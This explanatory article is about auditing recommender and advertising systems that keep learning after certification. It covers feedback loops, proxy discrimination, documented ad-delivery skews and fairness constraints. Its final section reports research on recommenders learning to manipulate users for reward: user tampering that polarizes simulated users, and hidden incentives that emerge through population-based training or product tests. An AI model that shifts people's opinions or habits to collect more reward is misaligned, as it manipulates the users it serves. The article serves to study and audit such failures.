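# Auditing personalization systems that keep learning after certification

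## How a personalization system keeps learning after release

A personalization system is software that chooses which advert, post, price or message each person gets. Social networks, shops, news sites and job boards all use such systems. Ordinary software behaves the same way until its developers release a new version. Many personalization systems also change between versions, because they keep training on people's clicks, purchases and viewing times, which changes what the next person gets. This makes them hard to inspect, since a system may behave differently a week after its inspection.

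*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) uses "assessment" as the broad term for checking that an AI system and its provider meet legal, ethical or industry requirements. An audit is an assessment in which auditors from the company or an independent firm read documentation, interview staff and test the system. A certificate is the formal proof that an assessor issues if the system passes. In a conformity assessment, a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets legal requirements; the EU's AI Act requires one for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most assessments also include surveillance, which consists of repeated checks that keep the certificate valid. One audit manager told Brecker and colleagues that finding a system fine once is no basis for saying it will stay fine.

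### One turn of the cycle

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) described a Microsoft service that MSN used to choose the top news article on its page. The paper's vocabulary is still the common one. The context is whatever the software has on record about the person and the moment, such as location and browsing history. The action is the article chosen. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, here clicks. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each context.

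An invented job site, small enough to work through by hand, shows the parts in motion. Each visitor gets one of two adverts, H for a higher-paid job or L for a lower-paid one. The site's only information about a visitor is the district, north or south, and the reward is a click. One turn of the cycle runs like this:

1. A visitor from the south opens the page. "South" is the context.
2. The current policy gives H a probability of 0.05 in the south and L a probability of 0.95. The software draws at random, and the draw happens to fall on H. The log records the district, the advert, and the probability that this advert had of coming up, 0.05. That last number is the propensity.
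3. The visitor clicks, and a reward of 1 goes into the log.
4. The training program updates its estimates. Before this visit, southern visitors had clicked H 50 times in 1,001 showings (4.995%) and L 50 times in 1,000 (5.000%). H now stands at 51 in 1,002, or 5.09%.
5. H has the higher estimate, so the next policy gives it a probability of 0.95 in the south.

A single click has reversed the odds for a whole district. This can happen only when there is a near-tie, and a real system would seldom update after one click. Che and McInerney (2025) point out in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that production recommenders typically collect a batch of data, such as a day's worth, and then update. The logic is the same, but the odds change in larger, less frequent steps.

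The log records the reward for the advert that the visitor saw, but never the reward that the other advert would have received. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where the correct label ("dog") shows whether each possible answer is right or wrong. On the job site, nobody can learn H's click rate unless some people see H, so the current policy limits what future training data can contain. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs shape the data it learns from next.

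The loop can go wrong in mundane ways. Clicks on clickbait arrive before slower rewards do, so training favors clickbait for a time. MSN's editors sometimes pinned a breaking story over the algorithm's choice. A typical system would have logged only the pinned story, leaving the training program with an incorrect record of what the algorithm did.

### Bandits and reinforcement learning

The job site runs a contextual bandit, a learner that takes some facts about a person, picks one action, observes a reward, and aims to maximize only that immediate reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can find the best one only by playing. The bandit looks for the policy with the highest average reward r(x, a), where x is the context and a is the action. This assumes that what a visitor sees today doesn't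 affect who visits tomorrow or their state of mind.

Reinforcement learning (RL) covers learning from reward where an action may also change later situations. In its full form, the learner maximizes the sum r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over a series of decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) draws the same boundary, limiting its conclusions about bandits to one-step assignment and leaving long-horizon control aside.

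*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy model that makes it easy to calculate the difference between a bandit and full RL. Watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span. After each video, the new span is half the old one plus the video's quality. Suppose the span starts at 1. A video of quality 0.5 produces 0.5 units of watch time and leaves the span at 1. A video of quality 0.2 produces 0.2 units and leaves the span at 0.7, so a second video, of quality 0.5, then produces 0.35 units instead of 0.5. When evaluating the weak video, a bandit counts only its 0.2 units of watch time, while full RL also counts the 0.15 units lost on the next video.

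Industry labels do not follow this distinction closely. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes podcast recommendation at Spotify, where the reward that matters arrives late and the algorithm estimates it from early signals. After A/B tests (live comparisons on randomly split users), Spotify rolled out a method based on part of this work to all users. The learner is still a bandit despite the delay, and the paper leaves the case where actions change later situations to future work.

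The opposite mismatch occurs at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the company's advert-ranking method reinforcement learning, but the method's objective compares the adverts within one list by their expected revenue and has no term for the user's later visits. By the definitions above, the method is closer to a bandit. An auditor who reads "RL" in a company's documentation therefore still has to check what quantity the training adds up and over what period.

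### Exploration

The simplest policy always takes the action with the best estimate so far. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show how this greedy rule gets stuck in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. Suppose three actions succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the learner starts with an estimate of 50% for each. By chance it tries the third action first and succeeds twice. The estimate for that action rises while the other two stay at 50%, so the learner keeps choosing it. Its estimate settles at the true 70%, which is still above 50%, so the learner may never try the best action.

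The solution is exploration, which means deliberately taking actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. Epsilon-greedy is the simplest version. With probability ε (epsilon), the software picks one of all K actions at random, and otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. Since the random pick can also select the best-looking action, that action's total probability is 1 − ε + ε/K, and each other action's probability is ε/K. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses this rule with ε = 0.1 in simulations. With two adverts, that value gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

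Uniform random exploration is crude, but according to Che and McInerney, production recommenders often use it instead of cleverer methods because it is easy to run and works with any prediction model. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a live test of five push messages that reserved 10% of decisions for uniform random choice, so each message had at least a 2% chance of being chosen.

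Thompson sampling directs more of its experiments to actions that could plausibly be the best. It was introduced in 1933 as a way to divide patients between two treatments in clinical trials. For each action, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the true success rate, which is wide when data are scarce and narrow when they are plentiful. For clicks, this is usually a beta distribution with two parameters, one of which goes up by 1 with each click and the other by 1 each time the action is shown but not clicked. At every decision, the algorithm draws one rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. An action's propensity therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one.

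Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. More trials of the third action would show a good deal about how well it works, while more trials of the second would show nothing useful. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would choose the first with probability 0.93 and each of the others with probability 0.03, so it would waste half of its trials of the other two actions on the second.

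Under epsilon-greedy, an action's propensity takes one of two values, depending on whether the action is the current favourite. Under Thompson sampling, the propensity changes gradually with each update and can fall so low that the action almost never appears in the log. The simulations in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* prevent this by keeping every probability at or above 0.01.

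The job site uses epsilon-greedy. On the day of its assessment, each visitor saw H with probability 0.5, and the site started learning afterwards. Its visitors belong to two groups, A and B, that the law protects from unequal treatment. The site has no record of which group each visitor belongs to.

| District | Share of visitors | Group A / group B | Click rate of H | Click rate of L | Probability of H on assessment day | Probability of H once the estimates settle |
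|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 80% / 20% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | 50% | 20% / 80% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The overall click rate, which the site uses to measure its own performance, rises from 5.2% to 5.47%, with most of the gain in the north.

The estimates can take many visitors to settle, though. A gap of twice its standard error is a rough threshold for telling a real difference from luck. By that standard, if the site showed the two adverts equally often, it would need about 8,300 northern visitors to establish that H does better there. The southern gap is only 0.2 percentage points, so detecting it would take about 186,000 southern visitors. Under the 0.95/0.05 split, the southern figure rises to roughly 960,000 because one advert gets few showings. Until then, H can become the southern favourite by chance for a while and then lose that place. Someone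 who samples the site on two different days might therefore find opposite policies in the south, even though nobody has changed anything.

### Three sources of change

Drift is any change in a system's behaviour after its assessment. One source is the site's own learning. Brecker and colleagues, who interviewed 26 engineers, assessors and researchers in 2022, call this kind of drift "change by design". They distinguish it from change by accident, which includes shifts in the outside world, and from change through staff updates.

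A change in the population can change a system's results even if its policy stays the same. If northerners made up two thirds of the job site's visitors, the share of all visitors who see H would rise from 50% to 65%, with the table above unchanged. Real cases have been more serious. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. The property company Zillow lost $304 million on an algorithm that overvalued houses as the market turned, and in November 2021 it shut down the business that used it.

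Engineers' releases are the third source. A release may bring a new model design, a different reward, or a business rule that overrides the model's output. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes separate schedules for learning and releases: small local adjustments within the hour, a full copy of the latest parameters every hour, and complete retraining after days or weeks if engineers change the architecture. Releases are getting harder to distinguish from learning from the outside. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RecoGEM*, report that Kuaishou has run around twenty variants of the rule that decides which candidate items to keep at each step of the search for a recommendation. Its engineers can swap such rules while the system serves live traffic, much as they swap in newly trained weights.

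The sources also affect one another. When breaking news drew MSN's readers to a new subject, the learner adapted to them, so a change in the population changed the policy. The policy can also change the population. Dean and colleagues stress that recommendations shape what viewers like and what creators decide to make, and the recommender then trains on the result. A shift in the audience that looks external may therefore have started with the policy. For an investigator, the sources differ in where to look first. A release normally has an engineer and a date attached to it, and learning leaves a record of parameter updates, if somebody kept them, but a change in the population leaves no trace in the software.

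### How often production systems update

Brecker and colleagues' interviewees said that most AI systems at the time could not learn on their own in operation, and that many organizations avoided even manual retraining for fear of making something worse. Large recommenders, by contrast, adopted continuous learning years ago.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) described a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that kept training after deployment. About once a minute, the system sent its live servers any changed entries representing individual users and items. It updated the rest of the neural network, which changes more slowly, once a day. The engineers backed up the training servers in full only once a day, so the live system passed through many states each day that were never saved in full.

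Liu and colleagues give uneven evidence for their conclusion that the interval between updates should be as short as possible. On a public set of advert clicks, they measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked advert above an unclicked one. It averaged 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly updates, so most of the gain came from moving to hourly updates. A live test on one of ByteDance's advert models found much larger improvements, of 14% to 18%, but it compared continuous training with none, so it provides little evidence on whether updating every few minutes is better than updating every few hours.

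Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that newly trained parameters took three to six hours to reach users in 2021–22, then 10 to 30 minutes, and have taken about one minute since 2024. Part of the reduction came from updating parts of a model separately while it continues to serve users, because Meta's engineers found that many models predict just as well with a mix of new and old parts. As a result, there may be no single version of such a model that made a given decision. Kuaishou's engineers instead run every request from start to finish on one consistent set of weights and rules.

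Yang and colleagues recorded weight updates throughout the day at Kuaishou, with a peak of 107 a minute, in a system that serves an average of 400 million people daily. This figure counts updates to live serving machines across a cluster, so it does not mean 107 different models a minute. In the company's advertising system, as Xue and colleagues describe it, the servers log what users do, a learner trains continuously on those logs, and new parameters go back to the servers in real time. Much of the reward used in training comes from a second model, which estimates how much revenue an advert would bring, so an audit of the advert model alone would miss an important part of the system. Kuaishou does its random exploration with this second model rather than on live users, because live exploration costs money.

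Slower schedules remain in use at very large scale. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, report that LinkedIn, with 1.2 billion members, updates its feed-ranking models once a day from new interactions. Very active members supply most of each day's data, so a minority of heavy users drives most of what the model learns after release. The LinkedIn team has so far seen no sign that this makes the ranking worse for other members.

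How much checking an update gets depends on how fast it has to go out. Meta offers the owners of its models three routes. On the slowest, Meta tests a new model for tens of minutes, then runs it on 10% of the servers for 15 minutes before the rest get it. The middle route allows a few minutes of light testing. On the fastest, updates go out in real time after basic sanity checks, and engineers rely on spotting failures quickly and rolling back the updates. This assumes that failures are rare and do less harm than stale recommendations would. Meta describes tests for broken models and worse predictions, but mentions no check on who sees what.

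## How unequal treatment emerges through stand-ins for protected traits

The job site has no record of which group a visitor belongs to. Yet once its estimates settle, it shows the higher-paid advert, H, to 77% of group A and only 23% of group B. The districts are equally large, so 80% of group A lives in the north, where H has a probability of 0.95, and 20% in the south, where H has a probability of 0.05. For group B the shares are the other way round:

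P(H | A) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

P(H | B) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

On the day of the assessment both figures were 0.5, so learning alone took the gap from zero to 54 percentage points. Within each district the site still treats the two groups identically. The gap is the product of two differences:

gap = (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.54

The first bracket measures how closely district tracks group, and the second measures how differently the policy treats the districts. An assessor who tested the site on its first day would have found that the second bracket was zero. Unequal treatment of a protected group through another feature that correlates with membership is usually called proxy discrimination.

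The gap is far larger than the difference in behaviour that causes it. Southerners click L 5.0% of the time and H 4.8%, a difference of two clicks per thousand showings. Epsilon-greedy gives the leading advert a probability of 0.95 however small its lead, so this difference was enough to make it favour L in the south. If H had led there by the same margin, both districts would see H 95% of the time and the gap would be zero. The site also gains little from favouring L in the south, because showing H with a probability of 0.95 everywhere would lower the overall click rate only from 5.47% to 5.38%.

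Deleting the district from the data would have the same effect, because H has the higher click rate over all visitors (5.4% against 5.0%). That works on a site with a single feature, but a large platform has thousands, and a visitor's browsing history, phone model and hours of use would still reveal a good deal about where they live.

### Learning from correlated features

Researchers have found skewed delivery of this kind on Facebook by buying adverts as ordinary customers. Facebook auctions each advert slot and ranks the bids partly by a relevance score, its prediction of how likely the user is to respond. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) advertised eleven kinds of job, with five photographs for each. All the adverts targeted the same audience, with the same budget and over the same 24 hours. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience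 over 90% male and over 70% white, while the adverts for janitor jobs reached an audience over 65% female and over 75% Black. Competition cannot account for these differences, because all the adverts faced the same rival bidders.

Clicks during an advert's run do not explain the skewed audiences either. In a separate test, a bodybuilding advert had a strongly male audience from the start, and a cosmetics advert had a strongly female one. Ali and colleagues swapped the two images after six and a half hours, and within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although men and women clicked at much the same rates as before. The researchers then made some images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across all US users, stereotypically masculine pictures still went to an audience about 60% male, and feminine ones to an audience about 45% male. Most likely, software classified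 the pictures and Facebook applied what it had learned from other adverts. A new advert can therefore start with a skew from earlier training that no outsider saw. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, later replicated the Facebook findings with European audiences.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether qualifications could explain gender differences in who sees job adverts on Facebook. They advertised pairs of real vacancies with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ by gender. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If qualifications alone determined who saw the adverts, both should have reached the same mix of men and women. On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a larger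 share of men. Delivery also followed the gender split of the existing workforces for software engineers (Nvidia and Netflix) and sales staff (a car dealer and a jeweller), and the difference was statistically significant in all nine runs.

The skew shrank when the researchers asked Facebook to maximize viewers rather than applicants, but it remained significant in at least two of three runs for each kind of job. So the advertiser's choice of goal explains only part of the skew.

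On LinkedIn, one run in nine showed a statistically significant skew, and it went against the existing pattern. This is weaker evidence of even delivery than it appears, because LinkedIn does not report gender. Imana and colleagues inferred it from each recipient's county, and in one set of runs they could not infer it for 31% to 43% of recipients. The driver pair in that set had about 900 usable impressions, enough to detect a gap of six or seven points but not a much smaller one.

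In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the method to colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have historically recruited heavily among racial minorities. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the researchers ran paired adverts for the two kinds of college, using neutral pictures, to audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. In all six tests, the for-profit college's advert reached a larger share of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. When they used pictures from the colleges' own adverts, which included students' faces, the gap for one pair rose from 7 points to 11.

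The job results from 2019 and 2021 are now out of date because Meta, Facebook's owner, has started correcting how it delivers housing, job and credit adverts under a legal settlement. The correction did not cover education adverts when Imana and colleagues tested them.

### Too little data on small groups

A learner's mistakes about a group also last longer when the group supplies little data. Suppose the job site gets 100,000 visitors a day, about half from the south and 1,000 from a small third district with the same click rates as the south. If the site shows the adverts equally often, it needs about 186,000 visitors from a district to establish that L does better there. The south supplies them in under four days, while the small district takes half a year. Once one advert leads and gets 95% of the showings, the wait grows to about 19 days for the south and more than two and a half years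 for the small district. During that time, chance strongly influences which advert the small district mostly sees.

*Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2020) connects the "cold-start problem" to unequal outcomes for minorities. Software has to learn from users' responses whether new content engages them, and a rarer group provides fewer responses. The working-paper version revisits the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's well-known 2013 finding that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up adverts for criminal background checks. On this account, results can be uneven even when the advertiser isn't prejudiced and the historical data isn't biased.

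Exploration can also widen access if the software directs it at people it has little data about. Suppose a company uses a contextual bandit to choose which job applicants to interview, and the software adds a bonus to an applicant's score when its prediction is uncertain. The bonus would be largest for people unlike those the company has interviewed before, so some of them would get interviews they would not have gotten under a model trained only to predict success. The company would then learn whether its low predictions for such people were right, which it could not learn if it rejected them all.

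The job site's exploration has no such tendency. It shows the trailing advert to a random 5% of the traffic in every district, whether the site gets a million visits from there or a thousand. Thompson sampling, which favours options with uncertain results, would behave more like the hiring software.

### Auction prices

Prices can skew delivery even if a platform predicts everyone's responses correctly. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) describes a Facebook advert for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was open to both men and women. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million. The difference was largest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45% more often.

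Women who saw the careers advert clicked it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), so a system that learned only from clicks would have favoured women. The gap in who was shown the advert did not vary with women's education or employment in each country, but it did fit with price. Women were more expensive to advertise to, especially at the ages where the gap was widest. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely to go on to buy something, which may explain the higher price. The careers advert started with a maximum bid of 20 cents a click, and shops willing to pay more could outbid it for women's attention.

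Lambrecht and Tucker did not randomize anything in this test, and they reached the price explanation largely by ruling out others. Ali and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in which they targeted one advert at one audience and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The share of men among the people who saw it fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones.

An auditor would struggle to find this mechanism by reading code. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the code would probably show only an effort to keep advertisers' costs down. The skew can also change without any update to the platform's model, for instance if retailers raise their bids to show ads to women before a holiday.

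### Feedback when unshown options leave no data

The advert studies show that trained systems skew delivery, but they seldom trace how a skew grows. Ali and colleagues did track some adverts over time, but the skew was there at the start. The clearest account of growth is a mathematical model of police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). The software it models sends officers to areas based on past crime records, then adds any crime they find to the same records.

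In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, East and West. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. Crimes in the area the officer didn't visit add no balls.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to East and 11% of visits to West. If East's share of the balls is x, its expected share of new balls is

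0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When East has 50% of the balls in the urn, 47.6% of new balls are East, which matches East's true share of crime. But as those balls accumulate, the officer visits East less. By the time East's share of the urn is 40%, only 37.7% of new balls are East. East's share of new balls is always below its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share tends to zero, which means the software ends up sending every patrol to West because of a difference of one percentage point.

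Even when crime rates are equal, the model's split settles at a random value whose probability distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every long-run split between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

The limit can take a long time to reach, however. With rates of 10% and 11%, the number of West balls has to grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of East to West balls to halve. A larger difference in rates speeds this up, and so does discarding old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the first district, although a share proportional to its crime would have been only 56.7%. Including crimes that residents report reduces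 the error, because those records do not depend on patrols. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the model's equations give the first district about 60% of patrols in the long run.

The underlying mistake is to count discoveries without adjusting for the number of visits that produced them. The job site would make the same mistake if it trained on raw clicks. After learning, about 950 of every 1,000 southern visitors see L, which gets 47.5 clicks in total on average, while the other 50 see H, which gets 2.4. L looks about twenty times as popular as H, although their click rates per showing are 5.0% and 4.8%.

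Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to visits. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the software drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and it drops 10% of those from the area with 10% of the patrols. Dividing each record by the probability of the visit has the same effect on average and keeps all the data. In the job site's log, that probability is the propensity. The remedy assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

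No such correction works for an option with a propensity of zero. If the job site stopped exploring in the south and H's click rate there rose to 6%, the log would contain no evidence of the increase.

### When skewed delivery is unlawful

Ali and colleagues use the neutral word "skew" for any difference in who sees an advert, because many such differences are lawful. A cosmetics advert that reaches mostly women, for example, is unlikely to raise a legal problem. But US federal law prohibits discrimination in how companies market jobs, housing and credit.

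Even a job advert may lawfully reach one group more than another. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, lets employers prefer qualifications that the work requires. This is why Imana and colleagues matched their vacancies by requirements. The job site might have a defence if H required a licence that far more northerners hold, but a slightly lower click rate in the south is not evidence of who can do the job.

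US law also distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently on a prohibited basis such as gender, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group much more than others. Disparate impact requires no intent, and it more naturally describes a site that has no group data. In their education study, Imana and colleagues argue that once an audit has shown disparate impact, the burden of justifying it shifts to the platform.

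It was less clear whether these rules applied to platforms. In 2021 Imana and colleagues considered it unsettled whether Title VII applied to advertising platforms. Platforms could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields them from liability for what others publish. Ali and colleagues thought their findings weakened that defence, because Facebook's own delivery system produced the skew after the advertiser chose a broad audience.

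Trying to correct a skew can also cause legal trouble. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to reach equal numbers of men and women by running a separate campaign for each. Facebook rejected the advert because federal law prohibits aiming a job advert at only one gender.

### Limiting the gap in advance

Courts often use an 80% rule, under which the less favoured group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. On the job site the ratio is 23 to 77, or about 30%. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, proposed building a limit into the learner itself. Engineers sort the possible actions into groups, such as adverts for higher-paid and lower-paid jobs, and set a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u for each group of actions. At every step, and for every context, the policy has to satisfy

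ℓ ≤ total probability of the actions in the group ≤ u

The bounds ℓ and u are the same in every context, so the average chance of seeing H in any set of users also lies between ℓ and u. Two sets therefore can't differ by more than u − ℓ, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to which set.

The simpler of the paper's two algorithms adapts epsilon-greedy. Most of the time, it uses the permitted probabilities with the highest estimated reward. Otherwise, it explores with a fixed set of probabilities that also respects the bounds, so the bounds hold throughout learning. Celis and colleagues prove that its total shortfall in reward, compared with the best policy within the bounds, grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions.

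On the job site, bounds of 0.66 and 0.95 on H would be enough to meet the 80% rule:

| Bounds on H | Group A sees H | Group B sees H | Ratio | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond epsilon-greedy | 77% | 23% | 0.30 | 5.47% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 65% | 35% | 0.54 | 5.35% |
| 0.66 to 0.95 | 89% | 72% | 0.80 | 5.41% |

The bounds in the last row reduce clicks by about 1%. The symmetric bounds above them lose twice as many clicks and narrow the gap less, because they withhold H in the north, where it has a clear lead. Intervening in the south loses fewer clicks because the adverts are nearly tied there. Celis and colleagues leave open how to choose the best bounds for a given level of fairness.

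Their cost estimates are higher than the job site's. In simulations with invented data, meeting the 80% rule cost less than 5% of revenue. More generally, capping the difference in probabilities at 1 − x cost roughly 20x percent of revenue for x below one half, so a cap of 0.6 would cost about 8%. They also ran simulations based on the habits of 21 news readers, with 81 articles a day in seven subjects. Under the tightest limits, the learners did little better than near-random choice. That test was deliberately harsh because it assumed that readers got nothing from subjects they had never read about.

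A cap on probabilities does not guarantee that people end up better off. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. Celis and colleagues' model also assumes that click rates stay the same whatever the site shows. Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Recommendation Fairness*, warn that when decisions change the population, enforcing a fixed fairness rule at every step can make unfairness worse. For example, a lender that equalizes approvals this year may leave more members of the disadvantaged group with defaults, and therefore lower credit scores, next year. Zhang and Wang therefore argue for monitoring fairness continuously in recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

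## How a system can learn to influence its users

Unlike the job site's bandit, a learner that adds up reward over many visits can gain by changing its visitors. In the attention-span model of Dean, Dong and colleagues, adding up reward made the learner avoid weak videos, which also suits the viewer. But adding up reward can also favour content that makes people easier to please later, and if they would not endorse that change, the system is manipulating them.

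### When hooking the user pays

Suppose a news app chooses between calm and provocative posts. A calm post averages 0.5 clicks and doesn't change the user. A provocative post averages 0.4 clicks from a new user but leaves that user hooked, and provocative posts then average 0.9 clicks on every later visit.

What the app learns to show depends on how much later clicks count in its training. Engineers set this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. A click on the next visit counts as γ clicks now, a click two visits away as γ², and so on. The two strategies are then worth:

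calm: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

hook: 0.4 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.4 + 0.9γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 0.5 for calm and 0.4 + 0.5γ for hook, so hooking the user wins if γ is above 0.2. An app with γ = 0.2 has very little foresight, since it counts a click on the next visit as a fifth of a click now and a click two visits away as a twenty-fifth. The threshold is low because the app loses 0.1 clicks once and gains 0.4 on every later visit. In general, a loss of c now and a gain of g on each later visit give a threshold of c / (c + g).

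A bandit, for which γ is zero, never gives up a click now to get more later, but it can still hook people by accident. Suppose the app runs epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and has no record of who is hooked. It starts by favouring calm posts, so each visit has a 5% chance of showing a provocative one. As more users become hooked, the average click rate of provocative posts rises. It passes 0.5 once a fifth of those posts have gone to users who were already hooked, which on average happens by the eleventh visit. The bandit then favours provocative posts and shows them 95% of the time.

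### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for influence on users that looks deliberate. It maps the causal paths from a recommendation to later reward. One path, which engineers want the system to use, runs through the record of what the user clicked. Another runs through the user's opinions, because a post may change what someone thinks and therefore what they click next month. If a system can collect more reward by changing the user's opinions, it can learn to tamper, though a particular system may never do so.

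Kasirzadeh and Evans test whether a trained system tampers by comparing it with a hypothetical system trained the same way in a world where posts never change anyone's opinions. If the two policies would recommend different things in any situation, the real system is exploiting tampering. In the news app example, provocative posts always earn 0.4 in the hypothetical world, so the hypothetical system shows calm posts. The real app shows provocative posts when γ is above 0.2.

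Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, each shown 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the posts learning their leaning. It spent the second quarter mostly on right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked, and then showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click. It polarized every user except the centrist in this way.

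The polarizing effect was part of the simulation's design, so the result shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists. It provides no evidence about how real people react to opposing views.

One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks expected from the user's original tastes, so that it gains nothing by changing those tastes. But people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the system. If someone became interested in politics through a friend, the system would keep withholding political posts because its reward would still be based on their earlier tastes.

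### Short-sighted learners in a longer loop

Keeping the learner short-sighted looks like a simpler remedy. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested how reliable it is. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's incoming data caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by changing its users' interests, or by driving some users away and keeping those who are easier to predict. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

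A learner has an incentive to cause a shift whenever doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if training gives the learner no way to pick it up, for instance because only the immediate score counts. They built two very simple "unit tests" to find out when training reveals a hidden incentive to the learner.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes the randomness from the first number in the next round. A learner that does this makes a larger error now, but its task becomes easier in the next round.

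The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A learner that counts only the immediate reward should therefore defect. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that the later effects of the learner's moves influenced its training.

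Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each one still trained only on immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate earlier had an advantage when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them.

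An ordinary product test could have the same effect. Suppose the news app's engineers compare two versions over 30 visits per user. Neither version is trained to consider future clicks, but one happens to favour provocative posts. After one visit, that version averages 0.4 clicks per user and the other 0.5. After 30 visits, it has a total of 26.5 clicks per user and the other has 15, so the engineers release it to everyone. An auditor who read only the training objective would find nothing about future clicks, so the auditor also needs to know how the company chooses between versions and over what period.

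Some learners failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly receives the rewards for defecting twice in a row (−0.5) and cooperating twice in a row (0), so cooperation looks better than it is in any single round. The bandit in the news app makes much the same error when it credits provocative posts with clicks that depend on what users saw earlier.

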